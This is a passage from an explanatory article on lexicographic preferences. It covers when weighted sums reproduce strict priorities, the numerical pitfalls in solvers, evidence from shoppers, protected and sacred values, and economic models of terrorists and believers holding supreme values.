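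This weight is valid only for this menu. At ε = 0.00001, the company accepts an added bankruptcy risk of almost 1 in 100,000 for each extra million dollars of expected profit. If the menu gains a safer merger, with a survival chance of 0.9799 and the same expected profit of 97.9, the weighted sum ranks it above Expand and Hold, but the lexicographic company ranks it below both. The smallest gap in survival chance is now 0.0001, so ε must be about ten times smaller.

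Letting the company randomise among plans has a similar effect on the ranking. Suppose it chooses Expand with probability 0.999 and Merge with probability 0.001. Its chance of survival is then 0.979999, just below that of Hold, so a lexicographic company prefers Hold. With ε = 0.00001, the weighted sum ranks the mixture above Hold. No positive ε ranks all such mixtures correctly, because their chances of survival can be arbitrarily close. The weighted sum still identifies the best choice correctly, since a mixture's weighted sum is an average of its plans' weighted sums and can't exceed the highest of them. This argument doesn't extend to games, where other players may respond differently as ε changes.

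### Linear problems

When the options form a continuum, there is usually no smallest gap δ, but Sherali and Soyster proved in *Preemptive and nonpreemptive multi-objective programming* (1983) that finite weights are still enough in a linear program. In operations research, "preemptive" means strict priority.

*Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* gives a formula for weights that are large enough. If all the coefficients are whole numbers and the weights are powers of N, it is sufficient that

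N ≥ 3 × Δ × c.

Here c is the largest sum of absolute coefficients in any one goal, and Δ is the largest absolute determinant of any square block of the constraint coefficients. If the variables must be whole numbers, the bound is multiplied by the number of variables.

The shopper in the earlier example has $100 and can buy the first good at $1 a unit and the second at a tenth of a cent. In tenths of a cent, the budget constraint is 1,000x + y ≤ 100,000. Here Δ is 1,000 and c is 1, so a weight of 3,000 on the first good is enough. Any weight above 1,000 would also work, but the weight of 100 that corresponds to ε = 0.01 fails. The bound depends on the prices but not on the budget. The same weight therefore works for a shopper with $1 or $1 million, but a modeller who studies the effect of falling prices must calculate the bound for the lowest price.

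With many goals, the necessary weights can be enormous even if every number in the problem is small. *Pareto-Optimal Linear Programming* (2025) proves this with a matching problem, which we can picture as ten employees choosing among ten offices in order of seniority. The most senior employee values office 1 at 1 and the other offices at 0. Each other employee k values office k at 1, office k − 1 at 10, and the rest at 0. Under strict seniority, all ten get the office with their own number. If employee k swaps offices with the next more senior colleague, k gains 9 and the colleague loses 1. To prevent every such swap, each employee's weight must be at least nine times that of the next employee. The most senior employee's weight must therefore be at least 9⁹, or about 387 million, times that of the most junior.

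Airlines face this problem when they build pilots' monthly schedules by seniority. Tellache, Meunier and Parmentier (2022), in *Linear lexicographic optimization and preferential bidding system*, describe a valid set of weights. Each pilot's weight is M times that of the next pilot in seniority, where M is at least the highest score any pilot could achieve. If M is 100, the largest and smallest weights for ten pilots differ by a factor of 10¹⁸, but standard computer arithmetic keeps only about 16 digits. Earlier researchers had concluded that weights were unusable for realistic numbers of pilots. Tellache and colleagues instead adapted the optimisation method to compare lists of scores directly, and solved cases from Air France with up to 150 pilots.

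Weights far below the theoretical bound sometimes work. In *Exact Lexicographic Scheduling and Approximate Rescheduling* (2018), doubling the weight from each goal to the next was enough in the scheduling problems that the solver solved within the time limit. But a modeller can't know that such a weight is large enough without comparing the result with a true lexicographic solution.

### Curved trade-offs

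A non-linear problem may have no weight that exactly reproduces the lexicographic choice. For example, the factory that causes damage x² produces ε/2 under a weighted sum instead of nothing. Zarepisheh and Khorram (2011) studied how to convert non-linear problems in *On the transformation of lexicographic nonlinear multiobjective programs to single objective programs*. Earlier work had attempted the conversion only for linear problems and finite menus.

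In *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) explain the factory's error as part of a general pattern. They study self-driving vehicles that must put safety rules first, then traffic laws, then comfort, then performance. An exact planner solves one optimisation problem per level, in sequence, many times a second. A weighted sum requires solving only one each time, so engineers want to know when it gives the same answer.

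The answer depends on how the model penalises a broken rule. Let λ be the rate at which performance improves as the vehicle starts to break the rule. If the penalty is the weight w times the size of the violation, a large enough finite weight stops the vehicle from breaking the rule at all. With one rule, w must exceed λ. If the penalty is w times the square of the violation, a tiny violation costs almost nothing. The vehicle then breaks the rule by about

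λ/(2w),

and no finite weight is exact unless λ is zero. For the factory, λ is 1 and w is 1/ε, which gives ε/2.

How serious this is depends on what the modeller measures. With ε = 0.01, the factory's output is 0.005 instead of 0, but the damage is only 0.000025. Making ε ten times smaller reduces the error in output tenfold and the damage a hundredfold. A modeller predicting the factory's damage can therefore tolerate a larger ε than one predicting whether it operates.

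Replacing the damage x² with its square root, x, removes the error for sure outcomes but changes the agent's preferences under risk. The lexicographic ranking of sure outcomes stays the same, because less damage also means a smaller square root, and the weighted sum −x + εx is largest at zero for every ε below 1. Under risk, suppose the agent must choose between damage of 0.25 for certain and a 40 percent chance of damage of 1. An agent that minimises expected damage chooses the certain 0.25, because the gamble averages 0.4, while one that minimises the expected square root chooses the gamble, because its expected square root is 0.4 and that of the certain damage is 0.5.

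Hajieghrary and colleagues also found that the usual practice of giving each level a much larger weight than the next can be wrong. In one example, the choice is two numbers, z₁ and z₂, between 0 and 10. The top rule is z₁ + z₂ ≤ 8, the next rule is z₁ ≤ 3, and the performance goal is to maximise 2z₁ + z₂. The lexicographic solution is (3,5), and any two weights above 1 reproduce it, including equal ones. Because both rules can be satisfied at once, the penalty for breaking either one only has to exceed the resulting gain in performance. In driving simulations, the calibrated weights for the three levels were nearly equal in nine of eleven types of scenario, whereas the engineers' rule of thumb had used 100, 10 and 1. In some cases the comfort rules needed a weight of about 89, which the rule of thumb had set too low.

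A calibrated set of weights also typically failed by the next sampled moment of a drive, and no single set was valid at all of them. Hajieghrary and colleagues therefore propose monitoring the weighted solution and returning to the exact method when the pattern of broken rules changes, though their monitor caught only some of the failures. The same applies to an economic model in which prices or opponents change between periods.

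If no weight gives the right choice, the agent may have a threshold instead of an unlimited priority. Suppose the menu is (10,0), (5,4) and (0,10), and the agent wants at least 5 units of the first good and then as much as possible of the second. It chooses (5,4). If the second good has weight 1, a weighted sum selects (5,4) only if the weight on the first good is at most 0.8, so that (5,4) beats (10,0), and at least 1.2, so that it beats (0,10). No weight meets both conditions, and the choice switches directly from (0,10) to (10,0) as the weight rises past 1. *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) calls options like (5,4) unsupported. Capping the first term at the threshold fixes the problem.

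### Numerical errors

Making ε as small as possible is not safe either, because the second goal must still be large enough for the computer to notice. Suppose a solver ignores differences in utility below some tolerance τ, and the modeller wants the second goal to break ties whenever two options differ on it by at least d. The weight must then satisfy

τ/d < ε < δ/R.

*A Non-Archimedean Interior Point Method for Solving Lexicographic Multi-Objective Quadratic Programming Problems* (2021) uses a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, which it describes as a de facto standard. With that tolerance and ε = 0.00001, the company's solver would treat plans as equal if they tied on survival and differed by less than $1,000 in expected profit. If some survival chances differed by only one in a million, ε would have to be about 10⁻⁸, and the solver would then treat plans tied on survival as equal even if their expected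 profits differed by up to about $1 million. The typical symptom of these false ties is that the choice among the tied options changes when the modeller switches solvers or lists the options in a different order.

Putting a large weight on the first goal instead of a small one on the second causes the opposite symptom. Solvers accept very slight constraint violations, and if one goal has a weight of 387 million, a violation of a millionth can add 387 to the weighted sum. In the office example, where each weight is nine times the next, that is more than the 91 that the three most junior employees together contribute when they get the offices with their own numbers. *Pareto-Optimal Linear Programming* warns that very large weights can magnify tolerated violations in this way. The modeller can detect the problem by checking whether the solution still satisfies the constraints after rounding.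 The 2021 interior-point method avoids choosing a weight by calculating with infinitesimals inside the solver.

Changing units can also accidentally alter the agent's priorities. If the modeller records profit in thousands of dollars instead of millions, every profit figure becomes 1,000 times larger, so ε must become 1,000 times smaller. Otherwise, the company will accept 1,000 times as much risk for the same profit. The bounded term y/(1 + y) also depends on the units, because it reaches half its ceiling at y = 1. It gives one dollar a value of 0.5, but 100 cents a value of 0.99. Writing the term as y/(k + y) makes the halfway amount k explicit, so the modeller can convert it when the units change. The break-even probability for a given sum of money has no units and should stay the same, so reporting it alongside ε makes such mistakes easy to spot.

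### Optimising one goal at a time

A modeller can avoid weights by optimising the goals in order, but this method also has numerical problems. FICO's *Preemptive Goal Programming Using Objective Functions*, part of the documentation for an optimisation program, explains how to allow each goal a small deviation from its best value, either as a fixed amount or as a percentage, before optimising the next. The deviation works like a threshold. If the company allows its chance of survival to fall 2 percent below the best value of 0.990, the threshold is 0.9702, which all four plans meet, and the company merges.

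With three or more goals, even a tiny deviation can have a large effect. *Lexicographic Optimization* gives an example for its fairness ordering, which compares the worst-off components first, and the same example works with a fixed order of goals. The options are lists (x₁, x₂, x₃) with x₁ between −1 and 0, the other two between 0 and 1, and

x₁(x₃ − 1) ≥ x₂².

The best value of x₁ is 0. This forces x₂ to be 0 and leaves x₃ free to reach 1, so the lexicographic solution is (0, 0, 1). If the solver instead stops at x₁ = −0.0001, the largest possible x₂ is 0.01, and reaching it forces x₃ from 1 to 0. Reducing the error in x₁ to one millionth doesn't help, because maximising x₂ still forces x₃ to 0.

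A weighted sum is safer in this case, because with weights of 1, η and η² it gives exactly (0, 0, 1) for every η between 0 and 1. *Lexicographic Optimization* proves that, for the fairness ordering, this kind of instability cannot occur when the set of options has flat faces, as in a linear program. It can occur when the boundary is curved, even if the set is convex and compact.

The same paper studies a smooth approximation to the fairness ordering. It finds that as the approximation becomes sharper, the two smallest components approach their correct values quickly, but the others can do so arbitrarily slowly, even when the options form a single line segment. A modeller who checks only the top goals may therefore miss a large error in the lower-priority goals.

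### A checking routine

The following checks catch most of these errors and require at least one lexicographic solution for comparison. Some software makes this easy. For example, the solver CPLEX accepts both weighted and ranked goals, according to AIMMS's *Multi-Objective Optimization*.

1. Calculate the break-even probability for the largest gain on the second goal that the model allows. If the agent will face smaller chances of achieving the first goal than this, reduce ε or use a bounded second term.
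2. For a finite menu, calculate δ and R from the expected values and set ε to about half of δ/R. For a linear program, use the bound on N. Repeat the calculation whenever the options, prices or probabilities change.
3. Multiply ε by the smallest difference on the second goal that should break a tie. If the result is below the solver's tolerance, use ranked goals instead of a weight.
4. Solve a few representative cases both ways and compare the choices as well as the value of each goal. Include cases in which options tie on the first goal, since these are the only ones that test the second.
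5. Divide ε by ten and solve again. If the choice doesn't change, the weight is probably small enough. If the error shrinks in proportion to ε, the trade-off is curved and the modeller must decide how much error to accept. If the choice among tied options becomes erratic, ε is too small for the solver.
6. Change the units of the second goal, adjust ε (and k, if the term is bounded) to match, and solve once more. Any change in the agent's choice points to a mistake in the scaling or to rounding error.
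7. When optimising one goal at a time, repeat the calculation with a tenth of the allowed deviation. If a lower goal changes by much more than the deviation did, solve the early stages exactly where possible, or compare the result with a weighted sum.

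## Finding out whether a real agent's priorities are strict

A modeller usually has to infer a real agent's priorities from what it chooses or says. No finite number of choices can prove that a priority is strict, because a large enough weight on the first goal would explain the same choices equally well.

The reverse doesn't hold, because some choices fit a weight but no strict priority. Someone who prefers (2,150) to (3,0) doesn't give the first good strict priority, though they could still give the second good strict priority. If they also prefer (3,0) to (2,1), neither good has strict priority. Any weight between 1 and 150 on the first good explains both choices. Observed choices can therefore rule out a strict priority, but the most they can show in favor of one is that the weight is at least a certain size.

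### What a refusal reveals

Suppose an agent maximises the expected value of Wu₁ + u₂, and someone offers it a gain g on the second goal in exchange for an added risk r of losing one unit of the first. If the agent refuses, W is at least g/r. If it accepts, W is at most g/r. For example, a person who refuses $1,000 to accept a one-in-a-million risk of losing one unit of the first goal must value that unit at $1 billion or more. Further refusals can raise this lower bound, but the priority is strict only if the agent would refuse every possible offer.

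The modeller can make the offer more tempting by raising the compensation or by lowering the risk, but only lowering the risk can distinguish a strict priority from bounded utility. Lowering the risk is also cheaper, because the modeller would have to offer the full $1 billion to learn as much from a certain loss.

Tests that use very small probabilities can mislead because people may treat those probabilities as zero. Someone who accepts a one-in-a-million risk may have ignored it, so accepting a one-in-a-hundred risk is more convincing evidence of a trade-off. A modeller can also ask people directly whether any benefit would be enough for them to accept the risk. The answer covers every possible offer, but it records only what people say.

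Surveys often offer too little compensation to show whether someone's priorities are strict. Suppose a commuter would pay 50 cents to save a minute, and every survey question offers to save at least 10 minutes for at most $4. The commuter always takes the faster route, as would someone who gave time strict priority. Killi, Nossum and Veisten (2007), in *Lexicographic answering in travel choice*, examined three sets of travel data to see whether apparently lexicographic answers came from a narrow range of offered trade-offs or from strong but ordinary preferences. According to Hess, Rose and Polak (2010), in *Non-Trading, lexicographic and inconsistent behaviour in stated choice data*, researchers usually use ad hoc rules to identify respondents who answer this way, and the choice of rule can affect the model's estimates.

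### Shoppers

Marketing researchers have the most detailed data on lexicographic choice. Yee, Dahan and colleagues (2007), in *Greedoid-Based Noncompensatory Inference*, asked 339 students to evaluate 32 smartphones that differed in seven features, such as price, size and brand. About half ranked all the phones, and the others first chose which ones they would consider and ranked only those. After an unrelated puzzle, everyone ranked two new sets of four phones, and the researchers used these rankings to test their predictions.

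The lexicographic model represented each student's preferences as an ordered list of yes-or-no properties. A student might first reject any phone that cost $499, then prefer phones that flip open, then prefer small ones. For 56 percent of students, this model predicted the ranking of pairs of the new phones better than a model with ordinary trade-offs did, and for 43 percent it did worse.

In the rival model, no property could have more than four times the weight of another. Yee and colleagues needed such a limit because an unrestricted weighted sum can reproduce any lexicographic rule over yes-or-no properties, as Jedidi and Kohli also point out. For the 16 properties in the smartphone study, weights that halve from each property to the next would be enough, with the largest 32,768 times the smallest. The 56 percent figure therefore comes from a comparison of strict priorities with moderate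 weights and is not evidence against large ones. The lexicographic model did about as well as an unrestricted weighted sum, correctly predicting an average of 74.5 percent of pairs, compared with 74.3 percent.

*Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants*, a study of personal computers, found that two-thirds of its subjects used some kind of lexicographic rule, a figure that Shi and colleagues mistakenly attribute to the smartphone study. Only one in five used the standard kind, which compares whole features in a fixed order. Yee and colleagues describe a 2004 analysis by the team that ran the computer study. For 67 percent of the 69 people in that analysis, lexicographic weights did not fit significantly worse than unrestricted ones. A lexicographic rule therefore describes those people's answers well, but other weights might describe them equally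 well.

The results also depended on the task. The lexicographic model did better than its restricted rival for 62 percent of the students who ranked all 32 phones, but for only 50 percent of those who first narrowed them down. This may be because people simplify more when a task is harder, although the full rankings also gave the researchers more data on each student. If the students were simplifying, their rules were shortcuts for getting through a long list, and a student who rejected every $499 phone might still accept one for a large enough discount on something else.

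The distinction may not matter for predicting purchases. *Randomized Algorithms for Lexicographic Inference* (Kohli, Boughanmi and Kohli, 2019) reports that lexicographic rules predicted choices between tablets better than a standard model with ordinary trade-offs. But a shortcut that works for one set of options is a poor basis for predicting how the same person would respond to a much larger incentive or a very small risk.

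### Choosing and matching

The way a question is asked can also make a priority look stricter. In 1988, Amos Tversky and colleagues compared two ways of asking people about public policies, job applicants and benefit plans. People either chose between two options or filled in a missing number that would make the two equally good, a method called matching.

Suppose one road-safety programme prevents 100 deaths and costs $50 million, and another prevents 90. Asked what cost would make the second equally good, a person may say $30 million. They should then prefer it at $20 million, but when asked to choose, they may still take the programme that prevents more deaths. This pattern is called the prominence effect. People choose the option that is better on the most important attribute more often than their answers to matching questions like the first one imply. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences*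 (1999) suggests that this attribute gets more weight when people are telling options apart than when they are making them equal.

Matching is a useful test because an agent that gave lives strict priority over money could not complete it. No cost would make a programme that prevents 90 deaths as good as one that prevents 100. A person who sincerely gives a number has therefore revealed a trade-off, though the question may have pushed them into naming one. *Moral preferences in helping dilemmas expressed by matching and forced choice* (Erlandsson, Lindkvist and colleagues, 2020) applied both methods to medical dilemmas. Participants first made two projects equally attractive, for instance by deciding how many male patients one of them must save. The researchers then studied how people choose between equally attractive projects. A modeller who has only choice data should expect it to overstate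 how strict a priority is.

### Values that people say they would never trade

Psychologists call something a "protected value" if a person says they would not give it up for any benefit. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) tested whether people maintain such statements when questioned. In one experiment, they asked 63 people about actions such as causing the extinction of a fish species, then asked some of them to imagine a benefit that would justify the action. Among people who did this for only half of the actions, the share of protected values fell from 48 to 34 percent for that half and hardly changed for the rest.

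Some changes of mind are consistent with a strict priority. People responded to the challenge in 51 cases in which they had expressed a protected value. In 18 cases they could think of no sufficient benefit, and in 20 they offered a like-for-like trade, such as losing one species to save several others. An agent that put saving species above everything else would make that trade too. People named a different kind of benefit that would justify giving up what they had said was protected in only 9 cases.

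A like-for-like trade does conflict with a rule against harmful acts, and many protected values seem to be such rules. Ritov and Baron, in *Protected values and omission bias*, found in three experiments that people with protected values showed a stronger bias against causing harm by acting than against allowing it. Someone who refuses to cut down one forest to save two others is not maximising the number of forests, so a model of this person should make minimising their own forbidden acts the first goal.

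Baron and Leshner also tried lowering the probability. They asked 49 people to act as a regulator deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The possible harms ranged from stomach aches to deaths and extinctions, and the benefits from cheaper wheat to halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries. A case counted as a protected value if the person said the wheat was acceptable only if it did no harm, or unacceptable even then. The table shows how often people approved the wheat when the benefit was certain.

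| Chance of the harm | Cases with a protected value | Other cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 43.0% | 85.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 28.2% | 72.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.6% | 50.6% |
| 1 in 10 | 7.5% | 33.7% |

If everyone's priority were strict, every row of the middle column would show 0 percent. In the 43 percent of cases where people approved at the lowest risk, they were therefore either making a trade-off or treating one in 10 million as zero. Rounding small probabilities to zero is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in a further experiment with 52 people, approval also fell as the number of harmful events rose from 1 to 125. In the other 57 percent of cases, people did not approve even at one in 10 million, which is consistent with either a strict priority or a very large weight.

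Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held". They were studying how to measure values for public policy, and they warn that their results don't predict behaviour. A person may say that no benefit justifies polluting a river and still buy products from a factory that pollutes one. And someone who accepts a trade-off about wheat in a questionnaire may refuse one over their home or religion.

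### Sacred values in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, surveyed people with much more at stake: 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All opposed compromise on the issues in question. The researchers classed as "moral absolutists" those who also rejected any trade-off for peace, however great the benefit to their people. This group included 54 percent of the students and the 46 percent of settlers who would never give up part of the Land of Israel.

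Each participant responded to one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, assigned at random. In one of the student experiments, the basic deal created two states and required Palestinians to give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem. In the second version, Israel also paid each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years. The third replaced the money with a symbolic concession, in which Israel formally gave up what it believed was its sacred right to the West Bank.

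The added incentive reduced anger and support for violent opposition among participants who were not absolutists, but increased both among absolutists. This happened with money and, in some experiments, with the promise of a life free from war. Symbolic concessions, by contrast, roughly halved the odds that an absolutist student would express intense anger and disgust, and cut intense support for violence among absolutist settlers by three quarters. Participants didn't consider the deals with symbolic concessions any more likely to succeed, so greater hope of peace doesn't explain the change.

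Neither a strict priority nor a large weight predicts that money will backfire. A lexicographic agent would rate the deals with and without money equally on the sacred issue and use the money to break the tie. An agent with a large weight on the sacred issue would also prefer the deal with the money. Ginges and colleagues suggest that people follow a moral rule against measuring sacred things in material terms, so the offer offends them. A modeller can represent this by treating acceptance of a payment as a further loss on the first goal. The other side's recognition or apology would then count as a gain on that goal, which would explain why symbolic concessions work.

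The experiment is better evidence of how people react to an offer than of whether their priorities are strict. It compared no added incentive with one fixed incentive, so it didn't look for the size at which people might accept. It also didn't vary the risk to the sacred value. Each person saw only one version of a deal, so the results describe differences between groups and can't establish any individual's ranking. The absolutists' refusal of every trade-off was a survey answer, much like the protected values that Baron and Leshner challenged. Ginges and colleagues themselves say that sacred values need not have infinite value, because people can trade one against another.

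The samples address a common criticism of earlier work, which usually relied on experiments with American college student volunteers. Atran and Axelrod draw this contrast in *Reframing Sacred Values*, where the surveys are random samples of the populations involved, and they also interviewed leaders on both sides. Atran reports similar backfire effects among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians, in a summary quoted in The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012). Some of these effects concerned values that were not religious at first, such as Iran's right to nuclear capability. These later results extend the finding to other conflicts, but they are not independent checks of it because they come from the same research team.

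Ginges and Atran conclude more broadly that calculations of gains and losses do not adequately explain political violence and self-sacrifice, because people may act on principle even when it conflicts with their prospects. Their experiments support this for reactions to a proposed deal, but do not settle whether the same people would give up any chance of success, or accept any personal loss, for the smallest gain on a sacred issue.

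### Terrorist groups

Researchers can rarely offer terrorists a series of lotteries, so they infer terrorists' priorities from past attacks, published statements and interviews. *In the Opponent's Shoes* (Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller, 2015) reviews this evidence and concludes that terrorists respond to incentives. They switch targets when security improves, and they use riskier tactics only when those tactics are more effective.

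This evidence shows that attackers respond to circumstances, but much of it is also consistent with a strict priority. Suppose an attacker puts success above everything else and has a 60 percent chance of success at one target and 50 percent at another. If new guards reduce the first chance to 40 percent, the attacker will switch to the second target. An attacker that considers its own safety only to break ties will use a riskier tactic only if it is more effective. Even saving money may reflect a strict priority, because a group can spend what it saves on further attacks.

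A more informative case would be an attacker who must choose between a 51 percent chance of success with certain death and a 50 percent chance with certain escape. Choosing escape would rule out strict priority for success, but choosing death would show only that the attacker values success at least 100 times as much as their own life. Real attacks seldom present such a clear choice, and the modeller usually doesn't know which alternatives the group considered or how likely it thought success and escape were under each.

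Interviews with people who had attempted suicide attacks and failed suggest that they acted for their cause, not for benefits to their families. Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller therefore recommend giving the cause more weight than the attacker's life. Bernholz's theory of supreme values makes the stronger assumption that a believer ranks an aim above life, which isn't needed to explain the interviews.

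Priorities may also change with events. The same two researchers' *Modeling State-Dependent Priorities of Malicious Agents* (2012) describes a model in which outside events affect a group's emotional state, which changes the weights on its objectives. Sri Bhashyam (2014), in a thesis also called *In The Opponent's Shoes*, calibrated the model to the period before the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. The thesis also includes an experiment that compared angry and emotionally neutral participants' rankings of a set of objectives, some of them self-destructive.

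The experiment measured priorities with swing weights, in which people rate how much it matters to move each objective from its worst level to its best, and the researcher rescales the ratings to add up to 1. If every objective gets a positive rating, the method produces ordinary weights, whatever the person's real preferences are. Swing weights can therefore show that anger makes one objective more important, but not that it makes the objective strictly prior. To test for strict priority, the researcher would have to add questions about small risks.

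Changing priorities also make it harder to rule out a strict priority, which is the one firm conclusion that choices can support. Let the first good be revenge and the second money, and suppose that a group chooses (2,150) over (3,0) in March and (3,0) over (2,1) in May. If its priorities are stable, the two choices rule out a strict priority for either good. But if an air raid in April led the group to put revenge first, each choice fits a strict priority at the time. A weight estimated from both choices would then not describe the group in either month. The modeller should therefore record when each choice was made and what had just happened, and test for strict priority only among choices made under similar conditions.

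## Modelling an adversary with a supreme aim

The economist Peter Bernholz's theory of terrorism and totalitarian rule assumes that some believers hold a supreme value, an aim to which they give strict priority over everything else, including life. The economists Jan Schnellenbach and Roger Congleton have since questioned parts of the theory. Schnellenbach argues that an ordinary utility function can explain the same attacks, and Congleton asks how anyone with such preferences would survive. The choice of model affects policy because the models differ on whether a government can stop an attacker with money, punishment or better defences.

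### Supreme values

In Bernholz's theory, a suicide attack is a rational choice by someone with unusual preferences. According to Schnellenbach's summary in *Appeasing nihilists?*, the believer makes no trade-off between ordinary goods and the supreme value. They will therefore give up a career, an income or their life if they think this will help to achieve that value. In *Terrorism as a Means to Win or to Regain Secular Power*, Bernholz (2017) expects new weapons technology and changes in the international political system to make terrorism more likely.

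Totalitarian rule requires more than a supreme aim. Congleton (2020), in *Governance by True Believers*, identifies two features of the belief systems that Bernholz holds responsible for it. Their followers are willing to die for the supreme value in some circumstances, and they want everyone in their society to share it. Together, these features can justify converting, exiling or killing people who disagree. A believer who is willing to die for their faith but doesn't want to make everyone share it might live peacefully among people who don't.

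Hillman (2018), in *Peter Bernholz, Totalitarianism, Terrorism, and Supreme Values*, concludes from the theory that force is the only answer to an adversary with a supreme value. Hillman argues that compromise requires people to accept one thing in place of another, which such an adversary will not do, so concessions will be one-sided. The review is openly polemical, and it attributes a single supreme aim to Islam as a whole, which a theory about individual believers cannot justify.

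The conclusion is also too strong for an agent with strict priorities. Suppose a group cares first about its expected share of a disputed territory and thinks that fighting offers a 10 percent chance of winning all of it. It would accept a treaty that gave it 20 percent for certain, because that is more than the 10 percent it expects from fighting. It would reject a treaty that gave it 9 percent and any sum of money. Strict priority therefore rules out side payments but not a deal over the aim itself. A group that wanted all or nothing would reject both treaties. The surveys of Israelis and Palestinians fit the distinction between side payments and deals over the aim, since symbolic concessions reduced absolutists' support for violence and money increased it.

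### A nihilist with a price

Schnellenbach studies terrorists who want to hurt an enemy more than they want to win anything, and calls them nihilists. A person's utility in his model is

u(y, u_O, ρ, ϑ),

where y is household income, u_O is the opponent's utility, ρ is reputation and ϑ is a reward the person expects after death. In a peaceful career, the person earns ȳ and leaves the opponent's utility at u_O. As a terrorist, they live on a different income y and reduce the opponent's utility to u_O*. They become a terrorist if

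u(ȳ, u_O, 0, 0) < u(y, u_O*, ρ, ϑ).

A lexicographic nihilist puts harming the opponent first. The inequality then holds whenever u_O* is below u_O, regardless of the two incomes and even if terrorism brings disgrace. Schnellenbach concludes that all such people become active terrorists and that the only way to stop them is to lock them up. This doesn't quite follow, because someone who could do more harm by financing other attackers would keep their job and donate.

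A moderate nihilist has a continuous utility function that falls as the opponent's utility rises. A large enough inducement would change this person's behaviour, but a small one may have no effect because the choice is between two whole ways of life. A shopper can respond to a slightly lower price by buying slightly more, but a suicide attacker can't replace a little terrorism with a little family life. A rise in peaceful income therefore has no effect until it passes a threshold, when the attacker gives up terrorism altogether. So refusing small inducements is no evidence that a person gives one aim strict priority over all others.

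Congleton, unlike Schnellenbach, thinks a believer is unlikely to perform a duty that will probably kill them, such as a suicide attack, unless their preferences are at least partly lexicographic. But any expected-utility maximiser will give up their life for a cause if the chance of success times the utility of success exceeds the utility of staying alive. Schnellenbach is therefore right that suicide attacks don't require lexicographic preferences, though attackers may still have them.

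Schnellenbach's evidence for nihilism is less convincing. He points out that some terrorists state aims they cannot achieve. For example, the leader of the group that bombed trains in Madrid in 2004 left a note that mentioned restoring Islamic rule over the Iberian Peninsula. Schnellenbach infers that such terrorists use these aims to justify a taste for destruction. But a believer with a strict priority would act on any chance of success, however small, so Bernholz's theory also predicts attacks in pursuit of nearly hopeless aims.

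An attack that makes the aim less likely is harder for Bernholz to explain. Schnellenbach notes that the Roadmap peace plan made an end to violence a condition of Palestinian statehood. Someone who put statehood first and believed in that condition would stop attacking. Someone who continues either has a different aim or doesn't believe that violence delays statehood.

Schnellenbach also models people who support terrorists without becoming terrorists. Their donations resemble contributions to a public good, which usually rise when the whole group of contributors becomes richer. Foreign aid could therefore increase the resources available for attacks. Gratitude might offset this effect, but only if the recipients see the aid as kindness rather than a bribe.

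Punishing a whole population can backfire too. It reduces the resources available to supporters, but they may retaliate by donating more of what they have left and by admiring the attackers more. It also lowers civilian incomes, so an attacker gives up less income by attacking. Schnellenbach expects more attackers, each with fewer resources. He prefers that intelligence services act only against active terrorists, because this gives other people less reason to retaliate.

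### Why the believer eats

A supporter with a strict and unlimited priority would donate everything and starve. Congleton therefore asks why someone whose duty outranks life spends anything on food. One answer is that staying alive can serve the duty. A person who wants to please a god with as many prayers as possible has to eat to keep praying. The other answer is that the duty may be bounded, so the believer can fulfil it with finite time and money, as with a duty to pray for a few minutes several times a day.

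In his model, a believer has a ranked list of duties, S₁ to S_M, and below them a set of ordinary goods. Duty i requires at least tᵢ* hours and eᵢ* of wealth. The believer has T hours and wealth W and allocates them in order of rank.

1. They complete the first duty if they can. This leaves T − t₁* hours and W − e₁* of wealth.
2. They use what is left for the second duty, then the third, until they have completed the list or run out of time or wealth.
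3. They divide anything that remains, T − Σtᵢ* hours and W − Σeᵢ* of wealth, among ordinary goods in the usual way, by weighing one against another.

Congleton calls these preferences semi-lexicographic. Staying alive is always one of the duties but never the highest.

Suppose a believer has 24 hours and 100 units of income each day. Supporting the temple comes first and takes 1 hour and 10 units. Food, sleep and shelter come next and take 10 hours and 40 units. Prayer takes another 3 hours and costs nothing. This leaves 10 hours and 50 units for ordinary life, and an observer might not notice anything unusual about the believer.

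Now suppose that an enemy threatens the temple, and defending it takes 20 hours and 80 units. That leaves the believer only 4 hours and 20 units, too little to live on for long, but they defend the temple anyway. Their preferences haven't changed. Congleton allows for this by making the requirements of each duty depend on circumstances. A modeller who estimated a weight from the believer's behaviour in peacetime would badly underestimate what they would sacrifice in an emergency.

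Bounded duties also affect how a believer responds to money. Suppose the believer's third duty is to give 30 units to an armed group instead of praying. With an income of 60, they give the group the 10 units left after the temple and their own needs. With an income of 80, they give the full 30, and with an income of 200 they still give 30. Aid to such people would increase donations only until they could afford the full 30. Schnellenbach's moderate supporters, by contrast, would keep giving more as they became richer.

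Congleton uses the term "zealots" for believers who spend everything on their duties. Some have an unbounded duty, and others are too poor to complete bounded ones. Extra income would give some of the poor zealots ordinary spending habits without making their priorities any less strict.

According to Congleton, the final chapters of Bernholz's 2017 book, which include *A Formal Model of Totalitarianism*, instead describe totalitarians with Cobb–Douglas functions of two goods. Congleton thinks Bernholz probably did this to avoid the problem of the starving believer. A Cobb–Douglas agent always spends some of its budget on each good, which avoids the problem but means that the priority is no longer strict.

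A Cobb–Douglas function also can't easily describe a suicide attack, because its value is 0 if death leaves the attacker with no income, however much the attack achieves. A modeller can use it for a regime that divides its budget between ideology and consumption, but should choose another function for people who may give up everything.

Strict priorities don't always lead to repression either. Congleton considers a ruling group whose highest duty, such as spreading its faith, is expensive, and a minority that pays taxes but will resist or emigrate if the rulers persecute it. The rulers may tolerate the minority because they need its taxes for a duty they rank above a uniform society. His example is the Dutch provinces, where officials largely ignored the illegal services of whichever church was out of power.

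In one version, the minority leaves when persecuted and returns when tolerated. Congleton gives the rulers a payoff of a when they dominate a minority that submits, c when they tolerate it, and e when it leaves, with a > c > e. He concludes that lasting tolerance is better if

c > πa + (1 − π)e,

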